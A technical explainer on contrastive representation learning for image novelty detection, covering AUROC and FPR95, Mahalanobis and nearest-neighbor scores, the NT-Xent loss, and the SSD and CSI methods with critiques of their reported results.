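# Contrastive representation learning with nearest-neighbor scoring for novelty detection

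## How novelty detection with learned embeddings works and is measured

Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether a new input comes from the same source as a machine learning system's training data. Data from that source are in-distribution (ID), and data from any other source are out-of-distribution (OOD), or novel. An OOD image is usually one that shows something from a class absent in training. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. Without a detector, it will label the selfie as some kind of food. In a self-driving car, where mistakes are more dangerous, a detector could hand control back to a human when the scene is unlike anything in the training data.

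One family of methods uses distances between embeddings, the vectors that a neural network produces from images. The network is trained so that related images have embeddings close together. One way to do this is contrastive learning, which pulls chosen pairs of embeddings together and pushes others apart. A new image counts as novel if its embedding is far from those of the training images, as measured, for example, by its distance to the nearest ones.

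### Score, threshold and error rates

In principle, the designer of a detector has only ID data. The detector gives each new input x a score S(x) and compares it with a threshold λ. If higher scores mean more familiar inputs, the detector accepts x as ID when S(x) ≥ λ and flags it as novel otherwise.

Setting λ requires no OOD data. *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) keeps part of the ID data out of training, scores it, and sets λ so that a chosen share passes. With 1,000 such images and a target of 95%, λ is just above the 50th lowest score. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) explains that the designer should do without OOD examples because novel inputs can differ from the training data in any number of ways, and knowing a few of those ways may bias the detector. However, according to *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing detectors, several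 earlier papers tuned their methods on the same OOD images they used for testing. OpenOOD tunes on separate OOD images from other categories, which is fairer but still gives the designer some help.

Two numbers dominate the reporting of results, and a small invented example shows how they differ.

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| 20 ID images | 95, 93, 91, 90, 88, 87, 85, 84, 82, 80, 79, 77, 75, 73, 71, 68, 66, 62, 58, 41 |
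| 10 OOD images | 74, 64, 60, 52, 47, 39, 33, 28, 21, 15 |

FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID images. Lower values are better. In this example, accepting 19 of the 20 ID images sets the threshold λ at 58. Three of the ten OOD images score above it (74, 64 and 60), so FPR95 is 30%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) interprets it as the probability that a random ID example scores higher than a random OOD one, so guessing yields 50%. The table contains 20 × 10 = 200 pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The OOD image at 74 outscores seven ID images, the one at 64 outscores three, the one at 60 outscores two, and those at 52 and 47 outscore one each. Those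 14 pairs are in the wrong order, so AUROC is 186/200, or 93%.

If a single ID score drops from 58 to 45, AUROC falls slightly to 92%, but the threshold has to drop to 45, five OOD images pass, and FPR95 jumps to 50%. FPR95 depends heavily on the least typical few percent of the ID data, so two detectors with similar AUROC can have very different FPR95 values.

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 reflects how rare novel inputs are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and FPR95 is 30%. The detector catches 70 of the 100, but it also flags 495 ordinary inputs, so only about one flag in eight is right. Papers also differ in which class they treat as positive, which changes FPR95 but not AUROC. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) treats ID as positive, as the example above does, while Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive. Read literally,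 FPR95 then becomes the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the first version of the toy set, that means catching all ten OOD images, which also flags seven ID images, or 35%.

### Names and settings

Several research communities work on nearly the same problem under different names. Yang and colleagues separate them partly by the kind of change involved. A semantic shift introduces new classes, while a covariate shift changes how known classes look, as when a photograph of a dog is blurry. In their scheme, anomaly detection may concern either kind of shift and treats the ID data as a single group. Novelty detection concerns only new classes. Open-set recognition also requires classifying known inputs correctly. OOD detection for classifiers is the same problem as open-set recognition, but the testing conventions differ. Open-set researchers split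 one dataset by class, for example treating six handwritten digits as known and four as unknown, whereas OOD researchers take one dataset as ID and quite different datasets as OOD. Outlier detection looks for strange items within a single given collection and has no separate training set. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), a follow-up survey, summarizes this scheme as background, labels it version 1, and identifies benchmark setup as its main distinction between open-set recognition and OOD detection.

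Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) define these terms differently in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They treat novelty detection as the extreme case of open-set recognition, with a single known class, and anomaly detection as the case where the training data may contain some anomalies. They concede that people use the names interchangeably.

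An experiment's setting is a more reliable guide to what it tests than its name. Tack and colleagues test their method in three settings. In the one-class setting, researchers take a dataset such as CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes), train on one class, treat the other nine as novel, and average the AUROC over ten such runs. In the second, the ID data contain several classes but no labels, and the novel images come from other datasets. The third adds labels, and the system normally has to classify images as well as detect novel ones. A cat counts as novel for a detector trained only on dogs but not for one trained on all of CIFAR-10, so an AUROC from one setting is weak evidence of performance in another.

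### Encoder, embedding and distance

Each of these methods consists of a representation and a score, and researchers can change one while keeping the other. A better result may therefore come from either one.

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a vector, which serves as the image's representation. Most later work copies the arrangement called SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) describe in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. Their encoder is a ResNet-50, a standard image network that outputs 2,048 numbers per image. A projection head, a small network with one hidden layer, reduces these to the 128 numbers used in the contrastive loss. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the head and keep the encoder, because they found that the encoder's output is a better representation than the head's.

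The penultimate feature is the vector that remains when the projection head is removed. In an ordinary classifier, the term means the vector just before the final classification layer. Sun and colleagues compared detection using the penultimate feature with detection using the head's output on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The penultimate feature gave better detection on all their test sets. They say this is likely because the head's much smaller output preserves less information, which is a plausible explanation.

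Many methods then normalize the embedding, that is, divide it by its own length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Every normalized embedding has length 1 and lies on the unit sphere, so that only its direction still counts. For two such vectors u and v with angle θ between them, the squared Euclidean distance expands to

‖u − v‖² = u·u − 2 u·v + v·v = 1 − 2 cos θ + 1 = 2 − 2 cos θ.

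Here cos θ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. For u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), it is 0.6, and the squared distance is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8, which equals 2 − 2(0.6). The distance is 0 for identical directions, √2 for perpendicular ones, and 2 for opposite ones. Since distance always falls as cosine similarity rises, ranking the training images by either gives the same nearest neighbors in the same order. A paper that reports cosine similarity and one that reports Euclidean distance may therefore be using the same score, if both normalize their embeddings.

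### Two scores for an ordinary classifier

Before contrastive methods, most detectors started from a classifier trained with cross-entropy. The classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of about 94%, and doubling the logits raises it to 99.7%. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability for the correct class, and it contains no term for unfamiliar images.

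The simplest score is the largest of these probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline but showed that its absolute value is a poor measure of confidence. Their classifier of handwritten digits assigned random noise to some digit with an average probability of 91%. The score can still be useful for detection, which only requires ID inputs to rank above OOD inputs. Real digits usually scored higher than the noise, giving an AUROC of 90%. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and photographs of scenes as OOD data, AUROC reached 95%.

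The other classic score, Mahalanobis distance, uses the penultimate features instead of the probabilities. It measures distance from the center relative to how much the features vary in each direction, which Euclidean distance ignores. For example, two-dimensional embeddings might be centered on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical. Euclidean distance puts point A at (4, 0) farther out than point B at (0, 3). But A is only 4/3 ≈ 1.3 standard deviations from the center, while B is 3, so Mahalanobis distance puts B farther out. If the cloud of points is tilted, the calculation first rotates the axes to line up with it. The inverse of the covariance matrix handles both the rotation and the rescaling.

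Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a detector. They compute the mean μ_c of the penultimate features f(x) for each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean:

M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

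*MahaVar* (2026) still starts from the same class means and shared covariance. The formula fits best if each class's features form a Gaussian cloud and all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justified this assumption by noting that such clouds imply a softmax classifier. But a network with a softmax output need not have Gaussian features, so they also showed that assigning each test image to the closest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax itself. In detection, with CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers from the SVHN dataset as OOD, the plain Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 93.9% and an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 89.9% and 67.5% for maximum softmax probability. Adding a small perturbation to the input and combining scores from several layers in a weighted sum raised AUROC to 99.1%.

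To investigate why the rescaling helps, Sehwag and colleagues measured AUROC separately along each principal direction of the features, with CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as out-of-distribution data. The directions with the largest spread, which dominate Euclidean distance, separated the two datasets least.

### The test sets

CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and using one as ID and the other as OOD is the standard hard test at small scale. Results depend heavily on which dataset is ID. In figures that Sehwag and colleagues compiled, maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 89.8% with CIFAR-10 as ID and 78.0% with CIFAR-100 as ID. The Mahalanobis detector fell from 90.5% to 55.3%, close to guessing, although with SVHN as OOD it reached 99.4% when CIFAR-10 was ID and 94.5% when CIFAR-100 was. The 100 classes are probably so varied that images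 from ten more hardly stand out.

For ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class version, most papers use four test sets that Huang and Li assembled in *MOS* (2021). *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) lists the sets' contents and sizes, and *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) shows that iNaturalist and Places remain in use. OpenOOD added two harder test sets, SSB-hard and NINCO.

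| Test set | Contents | Images |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Plants and animals in fine-grained natural categories | 10,000 |
| SUN | Scenes from 50 categories, mostly landscapes, fields and water | 10,000 |
| Places | Scenes from 50 categories | 10,000 |
| Textures | Surface patterns in 47 categories | 5,640 |
| SSB-hard | 980 categories from the larger ImageNet-21K | 49,000 |
| NINCO | Novel images picked by hand | 5,879 |

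Huang and Li chose concepts that do not overlap with the ImageNet classes, though a photograph of a scene can still contain an ImageNet object. The four sets differ in difficulty. Sun and colleagues used maximum softmax probability on a ResNet-50 and measured an FPR95 of 55% on iNaturalist, 68% on Textures, 71% on SUN and 74% on Places.

Researchers call novel data near-OOD if they closely resemble the training classes and far-OOD if they plainly differ. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sort the test sets by content, with other objects as near-OOD and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD. ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so they sort its test sets by how badly existing detectors do. SSB-hard and NINCO count as near-OOD because detectors do badly on them, so low scores on these sets partly reflect how the group was defined. The far-OOD group in their benchmark, OpenOOD, keeps iNaturalist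 and Textures, drops SUN and Places, and adds OpenImage-O, so its average is not directly comparable with an average over the older four sets.

### From 2020 to 2022

The main parts of the distance-based method appeared within about two years. In February 2020, Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen scored images by their distance to the nearest training images in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, using features from a network already trained on ImageNet. SimCLR appeared the same month, and by July Tack and colleagues had adapted it to novelty detection in CSI, which uses rotated images as negatives. In March 2021, SSD combined contrastive training with the Mahalanobis distance. In 2022, Sun and colleagues replaced that distance with the distance to the k-th nearest neighbor. They present their work as the first study of nearest-neighbor distance for OOD detection, and classify the paper by Bergman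 and colleagues as anomaly detection, with one ID class. Their claim to be first depends on that difference in terminology. Even so, CSI's score already included the cosine similarity to the nearest training image, which on the unit sphere is equivalent to a nearest-neighbor distance with k = 1.

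## Contrastive training without labels and the SSD detector

SSD needs only unlabeled ID images. Sehwag and colleagues train an encoder on them with the SimCLR loss, describe the embeddings by their mean and covariance matrix, and flag a new image when its Mahalanobis distance from that mean is large. The loss has no term for novelty, so any ability to detect novel images is a by-product of learning to tell the training images apart.

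### The NT-Xent loss

SimCLR's loss is called NT-Xent, short for normalized temperature-scaled cross-entropy. For each image in a batch of N, training makes two randomly altered copies, or views. Chen and colleagues use random cropping, color distortion and blurring. The encoder and projection head turn each of the 2N views into a vector, which is divided by its length to give u. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and the 2(N − 1) views of other images serve as negatives.

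For view i, whose partner is view j, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(u_i·u_j / τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(u_i·u_k / τ) ].

The product u_i·u_j is the cosine similarity of the two partners, so the numerator grows as they move closer. The denominator sums the same exponential term over the partner and all the negatives, so it grows when any negative comes close. The temperature τ divides every similarity before the exponential. The fraction is a softmax probability, and the loss is the cross-entropy for picking view i's partner from the 2N − 1 other views. The batch loss is the average over all 2N views.

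Sehwag and colleagues use batches of 512 images, so each view has 1,022 negatives. With CIFAR-10, about a hundred of those negatives show the same kind of object as view i. Training without labels cannot exclude them, so the loss pushes them away from view i like the rest.

The smallest case has two images and four views. Suppose view i has cosine similarity 0.9 with its partner, and 0.3 and 0.1 with the two views of the other image.

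| Compared with view i | Cosine | exp(cosine/τ), τ = 0.5 | exp(cosine/τ), τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 0.9 | 6.05 | 8,103 |
| Negative | 0.3 | 1.82 | 20.1 |
| Negative | 0.1 | 1.22 | 2.7 |
| Partner's share of the sum | | 66.5% | 99.7% |
| Loss | | 0.41 | 0.003 |

Both columns use the same embeddings. Moving them could still lower the loss substantially at a temperature of 0.5, but hardly at all at 0.1.

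### What the temperature does

Training follows the gradient of the loss, and in this example the pull on the positive pair is about 24 times weaker at a temperature of 0.1 than at 0.5. Larger batches do not remove the difference. If view i coincided with its partner and were perpendicular to all 1,022 negatives, the loss would be 0.05 at 0.1 but still 4.9 at 0.5, so training at 0.5 would continue to push the images apart.

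Lowering the temperature also gives the closest negatives more weight relative to the others. The negative with a cosine similarity of 0.3 weighs 1.5 times as much as the one at 0.1 when τ is 0.5, and 7.4 times as much when τ is 0.1. When τ is 0.001, only the closest negative matters, and the loss is almost zero once the partner's cosine similarity exceeds that negative's by 0.01.

Sehwag and colleagues attribute the effect of temperature on detection to this saturation, arguing that at low temperatures the loss stops improving before the network has learned good features. They trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, at four temperatures, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data.

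| Temperature | Classification accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.8% | 66.7% |
| 0.01 | 76.7% | 71.6% |
| 0.1 | 86.9% | 85.5% |
| 0.5 | 90.5% | 89.5% |

Accuracy and AUROC rise together, which fits their explanation, but four networks that differ in one setting cannot show that better features cause better detection. The best result came at 0.5, the highest temperature tested, so the optimum could be higher. A temperature of 0.5 also does not suit every dataset, since Chen and colleagues found it best for classification on CIFAR-10 but preferred 0.1 on ImageNet.

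### From embeddings to a score

After training, SSD drops the projection head and normalizes the encoder's output to get an embedding z for each training image. In its general form, the method then sorts these embeddings into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centers. Each cluster m gets its own mean μ_m and covariance Σ_m, and the score of a new image is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest cluster:

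s(x) = min over m of (z − μ_m)ᵀ Σ_m⁻¹ (z − μ_m).

A larger value means a more novel image. The clusters replace the classes used in the detector of Lee and colleagues, which needs labels.

In practice, Sehwag and colleagues use a single cluster. They took features from the end of each of the four blocks of a residual network and varied the number of clusters. More clusters improved detection in the first three blocks but harmed it in the last block, whose features gave the best detection overall. A likely reason is that NT-Xent spreads individual images apart and has no term that groups them by class, so the final embeddings may not form separate clusters. The experiment used CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, so the result on that pair involves some tuning, but they used one cluster for all the other pairs too.

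In *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Salhab, Ameyed and colleagues (2025) return to using many clusters. They link each SimCLR embedding to its seven nearest neighbors, split the resulting graph into densely connected groups, and measure Mahalanobis distance to the nearest group. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, they report an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 99.6% for SSD. This dataset pair leaves almost no room for improvement, so it is a poor test of whether clusters help. They also chose the number of neighbors that brought the number of groups closest to the true number of classes (13 groups for CIFAR-10's ten classes, 109 for CIFAR-100's hundred), information that a detector without labels would not normally have.

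SSD's score is parametric: it summarizes the training data in a fixed set of numbers. For a ResNet-50, these are 2,048 means and about 2.1 million distinct entries of the covariance matrix. Once SSD has computed them, it no longer needs the training embeddings, and it never measures the distance to any individual training image. Suppose that half the training embeddings sit at −1 along some axis and half at +1. A new image at 0 lies exactly on the mean and gets the lowest possible score, although no training image is near it. This example doesn't establish whether a neighbor distance would suit SSD's embeddings better. Salhab and colleagues mistakenly list SSD among the methods that make no Gaussian assumption. Ranking images by Mahalanobis distance from one mean is the same as ranking them by their density under one Gaussian.

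The case for rescaling by the covariance is easiest to see along the principal directions of the embeddings. If q_i is such a direction and λ_i the variance of the training data along it, the one-cluster score becomes

s(x) = Σ_i (q_i·(z − μ))² / λ_i.

Squared Euclidean distance is the same sum without the division by variance, so the high-variance directions dominate it. Sehwag and colleagues found that these directions were the worst at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Dividing by the variance helps only if the novel images stand out along the low-variance directions, which Sehwag and colleagues established for one pair of datasets.

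### How well it detects

The main experiments use a ResNet-50 trained for 500 epochs (passes through the training data), and most results are averages over three runs. Older label-free detectors do very badly on one of the easier-looking tests, in which CIFAR-10 is ID and SVHN is novel. An autoencoder, which flags images that it reconstructs poorly, has an AUROC of 2.5% on this test, compared with 99.6% for SSD. It almost always ranks SVHN's house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images, probably because the house numbers are simple to reconstruct. A network trained, also without labels, to recognize how far an image has been rotated reaches 97.9% on SVHN. When the novel images are CIFAR-100 objects, it reaches 81.2%, compared with 90.6% for SSD.

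To test whether labels matter, Sehwag and colleagues trained a second network with labels and cross-entropy for just as long and applied Mahalanobis distance to its features too. The answer varies across their AUROC results. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 and has larger images, but only 5,000 labeled training images.

| ID data | OOD data | SSD | Supervised features |
|---|---|---|---|
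| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 95.2% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 82.9% | 98.8% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.8% | 84.0% |
| STL-10 | Places365 | 88.3% | 64.9% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 45.2% | 75.5% |

They report that the label-free features did better on nine of sixteen pairs (56%). However, the published comparison has 23 pairs, of which SSD wins 15, ties three and loses five. Leaving out LSUN (a set of scenes), Places365 and ImageNet-O gives exactly sixteen pairs and nine wins, so the 56% was probably calculated before those test sets, which include SSD's worst result, were added.

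The comparison is fair to supervised training in one respect: because more clusters helped the supervised features, Sehwag and colleagues used either clusters or the true classes for them, whichever did better. But because the score is held fixed, some of SSD's wins are over a weak baseline. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, an ordinary classifier with the simplest score, maximum softmax probability, reaches 78.0%, well above both numbers in the table.

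SSD has an advantage when labels are scarce or crude. It did better on all six STL-10 pairs, and unlabeled images are easy to add; 10,000 more raised its AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 94.7% to 99.4%. When Sehwag and colleagues merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five groups or two, the existing supervised detectors became much worse, while SSD was unaffected because it uses no labels. If good labels are available, a variant called SSD++, or SSD+ in later papers, trains with a supervised contrastive loss instead. SSD needs longer training, however. Its detection lagged behind the supervised network's for about the first half of training, and on CIFAR-100 the number of epochs and the batch size mattered far more than network size.

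### A few examples of what is novel

The few-shot variant, SSDk, assumes that the designer has k images from each OOD class, where k is one or five. It computes a second mean and covariance from these images and subtracts the distance to the OOD mean from the distance to the ID mean. An image then scores as novel if it is far from the training data and close to the known novel images.

The second covariance matrix is hard to estimate. Five images from each of CIFAR-10's classes make only 50 embeddings, far too few to estimate the spread in 2,048 directions, so the plain sample covariance would have no inverse. Sehwag and colleagues therefore make ten altered copies of each image and use a shrinkage estimator, which blends the sample covariance with a much simpler matrix. With CIFAR-100 as ID, shrinkage alone raised AUROC from 69.6% to 77.1%, and adding the copies raised it to 78.3%, averaged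 over 25 random draws of the known images. SSDk solves an easier problem than SSD, because the designer has to know in advance what kind of novelty to expect.

### ImageNet-O and the argument behind SSD

The AUROC of 45.2% on ImageNet-O is worse than random guessing, which would score 50%. ImageNet-O consists of images from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes that an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. That selection should have hurt supervised features most, yet they reached 75.5%.

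The printed numbers are in some doubt because the paper's appendix reverses the two columns for the other ImageNet pairs. On textures, for instance, the main comparison gives SSD 95.4% and supervised features 85.1%, while the appendix gives SSD 85.4% and supervised features 95.4%. The appendix omits ImageNet-O, and one online version of the paper ends with a leftover drafting note to check the ImageNet-O number. If all the ImageNet columns in the main comparison were swapped, the 45.2% would belong to the supervised network. *CADet* (Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) makes that less likely, since it lists 80.2% for Mahalanobis distance on a supervised ResNet-50, which is close to 75.5% and far from 45.2%.

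If the result stands, it is a problem for the reasoning that makes SSD plausible in the first place. That reasoning needs three premises:

1. To match two views of an image among a thousand others, the encoder must represent much of what makes one image different from another.
2. The same features also capture what makes an image of a new class different from the training images.
3. Because of that difference, new images land outside the region that the training embeddings occupy, far from the mean relative to the training data's own spread.

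The ImageNet-O results mainly cast doubt on the assumption that novel images land far from the mean of the training data. With a single known image per class, SSDk raised the AUROC on ImageNet-O from 45.2% to 89.4%, and with five to 93.3%. It used the same encoder, so the embeddings already contained information that separates the two datasets. The novel images evidently differed from the training images without being far from their mean. This is plausible for ImageNet because its 1,000 classes spread the training data so widely that an unfamiliar object can fall among them.

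The detector in *CADet* supports this reading. It also uses a ResNet-50 trained contrastively on ImageNet without labels, but it scores images differently. It makes 50 altered copies of the test image, and the score is a weighted sum of how similar the copies are to each other and how similar they are on average to copies of 300 held-out ImageNet images. On ImageNet-O it reaches 82.3%, slightly above the supervised Mahalanobis result, so contrastive features do not fail there in general.

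Most of the separation on new classes comes from the similarity to the held-out images. Averaging cosine similarities over a reference set amounts to comparing the test image with the average of the reference embeddings, so this part of the score is also a distance from a center, but without the covariance. Dividing by the covariance may therefore explain SSD's poor result on ImageNet-O, but the two encoders differ too much to tell. Guille-Escuret and colleagues trained for 800 epochs at a temperature of 0.1, while SSD's standard setup uses 500 epochs and 0.5. Their detector was weaker than supervised Mahalanobis on iNaturalist (83.4% against 89.5%). They suggest this may be because contrastive features depend heavily on backgrounds, and iNaturalist's backgrounds resemble ImageNet's.

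A more fundamental objection is that features learned for telling images apart may not capture new classes. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that such features can fail completely. Suppose an image consists of two statistically independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and that the label-free training task depends only on x₁ while the classes depend only on x₂. A representation that keeps exactly what the task needs then contains no information about the classes, so no score computed from it can distinguish known classes from new ones. Selecting the training images by class does not help. They call this label blindness and illustrate it with a SimCLR network that has to detect unfamiliar facial expressions but responds little to the mouth and eyebrows.

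The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Real encoders do not discard all the information they could, and the classes in photographs of objects are rarely independent of the features that distinguish one photograph from another. In a milder, more realistic version, they use Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error rate when two variables share little information, to argue that detection becomes unreliable well before independence is complete. The choice of views also matters. Training with color distortion teaches the encoder to ignore color, which is harmless for telling cars from trucks but not for classes that differ mainly in color.

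Yang, Yu and Desell attribute the good results of SSD and similar methods on common benchmarks to the pairing of unrelated datasets. House numbers, for example, differ from CIFAR-10 images in many ways besides their class, and a detector can succeed by using any of these differences. They propose a harder test that randomly splits the classes of one dataset into known and novel, so that both groups look alike in every other respect. In their experiments, existing label-free detectors fail this test under the conditions the theorem describes. The few-shot results suggest that label blindness is not the main problem on ImageNet-O, where the information was present but the score did not capture it.

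### Training on a single class

One-class data create a similar difficulty. If all the training images show dogs, NT-Xent still pushes the embeddings of different images apart, and they can cover so much of the sphere that no empty region is left for a cat. For this setting, Sehwag and colleagues added a penalty, with a weight of 0.01, that pulls each embedding toward the mean of its batch, and they lowered the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1. The lower temperature had reduced AUROC in the ten-class experiment, but here early saturation is useful because it keeps the loss from separating the images too far.

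SSD averaged an AUROC of 90.0% when each CIFAR-10 class in turn was the only known class, with results ranging from 82.7% for airplanes to 98.5% for automobiles. The best earlier method in the SSD paper's comparison averaged 88.2%, and CSI, which appeared at about the same time, reached 94.3%.

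## CSI and the use of shifted images as negatives

Contrastive training makes the encoder's features insensitive to the alterations that separate two views of an image, such as cropping and color changes. Chen and colleagues found that adding rotation to these alterations can make SimCLR's features worse for classification, and Tack and colleagues found that it also harms novelty detection. With one CIFAR-10 class at a time as ID data, adding rotation lowered SimCLR's average AUROC from 87.9% to 76.5%. Tack and colleagues' method, CSI (contrasting shifted instances), uses the rotated copies as negatives instead, and it reached 94.3%.

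A shifted instance is a copy of a training image that differs so much from ordinary training data that the loss treats it as a separate image. An encoder trained to ignore rotation gives an upright dog and a dog turned on its side nearly the same embedding, so it can discard information about how the parts of a dog are normally arranged. Training the encoder to separate the two images makes it keep some of that information, which probably also helps it tell a dog from something else.

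### The loss

CSI needs a set of shifts, one of which leaves the image as it is. The standard version uses rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Each training step has three parts:

1. Rotate each of the B photographs in the batch in all four ways, which gives 4B images.
2. Make two views of each of these images by random cropping, mirroring and color changes.
3. Compute SimCLR's NT-Xent loss as if the 4B images had nothing to do with each other.

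Two views form a positive pair only if they come from the same photograph at the same rotation. Each batch contains 128 photographs, or 512 images after rotation, with two views of each image, so each view has 1,022 negatives. Six of these show the same photograph at a different rotation, 254 show other photographs at the same rotation, and 762 show other photographs at different rotations. The contrastive term computed from these pairs is L_con-SI.

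The other term trains a linear layer on top of the encoder to predict which of the four rotations a view has. It is an ordinary cross-entropy loss:

L_cls-SI = average over all views v of −log p(rotation of v | v).

CSI adds the two terms with equal weight:

L_CSI = L_con-SI + L_cls-SI.

Predicting rotations was already a way to detect novelty, because a network that has learned to recognize how pictures of dogs are rotated is often less certain about the rotation of other objects. The best earlier one-class result on CIFAR-10 that Tack and colleagues list, 90.1%, came from a network that predicted rotations and sideways movements of the image. Tack and colleagues trained CSI's network, a ResNet-18, for 1,000 epochs at a temperature of 0.5.

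### The score

SSD discards the projection head after training, but CSI uses the head's output z for its contrastive score. The basic version multiplies the cosine similarity to the nearest training image by the length of the test embedding, which tends to be greater for familiar images:

s_con(x) = max over m of cos(z(x), z(x_m)) · ‖z(x)‖,

where x_m runs over the training images. A higher score means a more familiar image.

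CSI then rotates the test image in all four ways and compares each copy with the training images at the same rotation. With S for a rotation and a_S for its weight, the sum is

s_con-SI(x) = Σ_S a_S · s_con(S(x); {S(x_m)}).

The weight a_S is one divided by the average length of the training embeddings at that rotation, so no rotation dominates just because its embeddings are long. For example, if the average length is 15, a test copy with length 12 and a highest cosine similarity of 0.8 contributes 0.8 × 12 / 15 = 0.64, compared with an average of 1 for training images.

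The rotation classifier supplies the rest of the score. For each rotated copy, CSI takes the logit for the correct rotation, weights it in a similar way (b_S) and adds up the results:

s_cls-SI(x) = Σ_S b_S · logit_S(S(x)), and s_CSI(x) = s_con-SI(x) + s_cls-SI(x).

Finally, CSI averages this score over random crops and color changes of the test image. Increasing the number of altered copies per test image from 4 to 40 raised AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 94.1%. Fixing the crop size raised it to the reported 94.3%.

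Searching for the nearest training image at every rotation takes memory and time, but CSI performs almost as well without the full training set. Tack and colleagues grouped the training embeddings with k-means and kept only the cluster centers. With 1% as many centers as training images (50 per rotation for a CIFAR-10 class), AUROC was 94.2%. On ImageNet-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet, it fell from 91.6% with the full set to 91.1%. Either a few centers represent a single class well, or much of CSI's detection performance comes from the parts of the score that use no training images at test time (the embedding length and the rotation classifier).

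### What each part contributes

Tack and colleagues trained one-class CIFAR-10 detectors with each part of the loss, using the matching score each time.

| Training loss | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SimCLR | 87.9% |
| Rotation classifier only | 88.6% |
| Contrastive term with rotated negatives | 91.6% |
| Both terms (CSI) | 94.3% |

The jump from 76.5% to 94.3% overstates the effect of changing rotated copies from positives to negatives, because the 94.3% includes the classifier. With the contrastive term alone, using the copies as negatives instead of positives still gains 15 points.

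Another experiment kept the fully trained network and varied the score. The basic score, applied to one copy of each test image, gave 91.3%, so about half of CSI's 6.4-point gain over SimCLR remains without the elaborate scoring. The classifier's part of the score did slightly better than the contrastive part (93.8% against 93.3%), although the classifier was the weaker training loss.

CSI's features are no better than SimCLR's for ordinary classification. A linear classifier on its encoder identified CIFAR-10's classes with 90.2% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for SimCLR. Accuracy and detection had improved together in the temperature experiment with SSD, but this result is some evidence that detection can improve without accuracy improving. However, the accuracy figures are for encoders trained on all ten classes, while the ablation used encoders trained on one.

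### Choosing the shift

Alterations other than rotation could also supply negatives, but a designer without OOD data can't choose among them by trying each on the test set. Tack and colleagues propose a measure called OOD-ness. They train plain SimCLR on the ID data, alter held-out ID images, and compute the AUROC of the basic contrastive score for distinguishing the originals from the altered copies. A high value means the alteration takes images far from the training data. They then use each alteration as a positive or as a negative on one-class CIFAR-10, where plain SimCLR has an AUROC of 87.9%.

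| Alteration | OOD-ness | AUROC as positive | AUROC as negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2% | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Shuffling equal parts of the image | 83.8% | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Masking out a patch (Cutout) | 79.5% | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 76.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4% | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Edge filter (Sobel) | 69.2% | 85.0% | 88.3% |

All six alterations help when used as negatives, and five of them hurt when used as positives. The two best negatives, rotation and shuffling, also have the highest OOD-ness. OOD-ness is a poor guide to the other four, since masking ranks third on it but is the second-worst negative. Combining rotation with noise, blur or shuffling adds at most 0.4 points.

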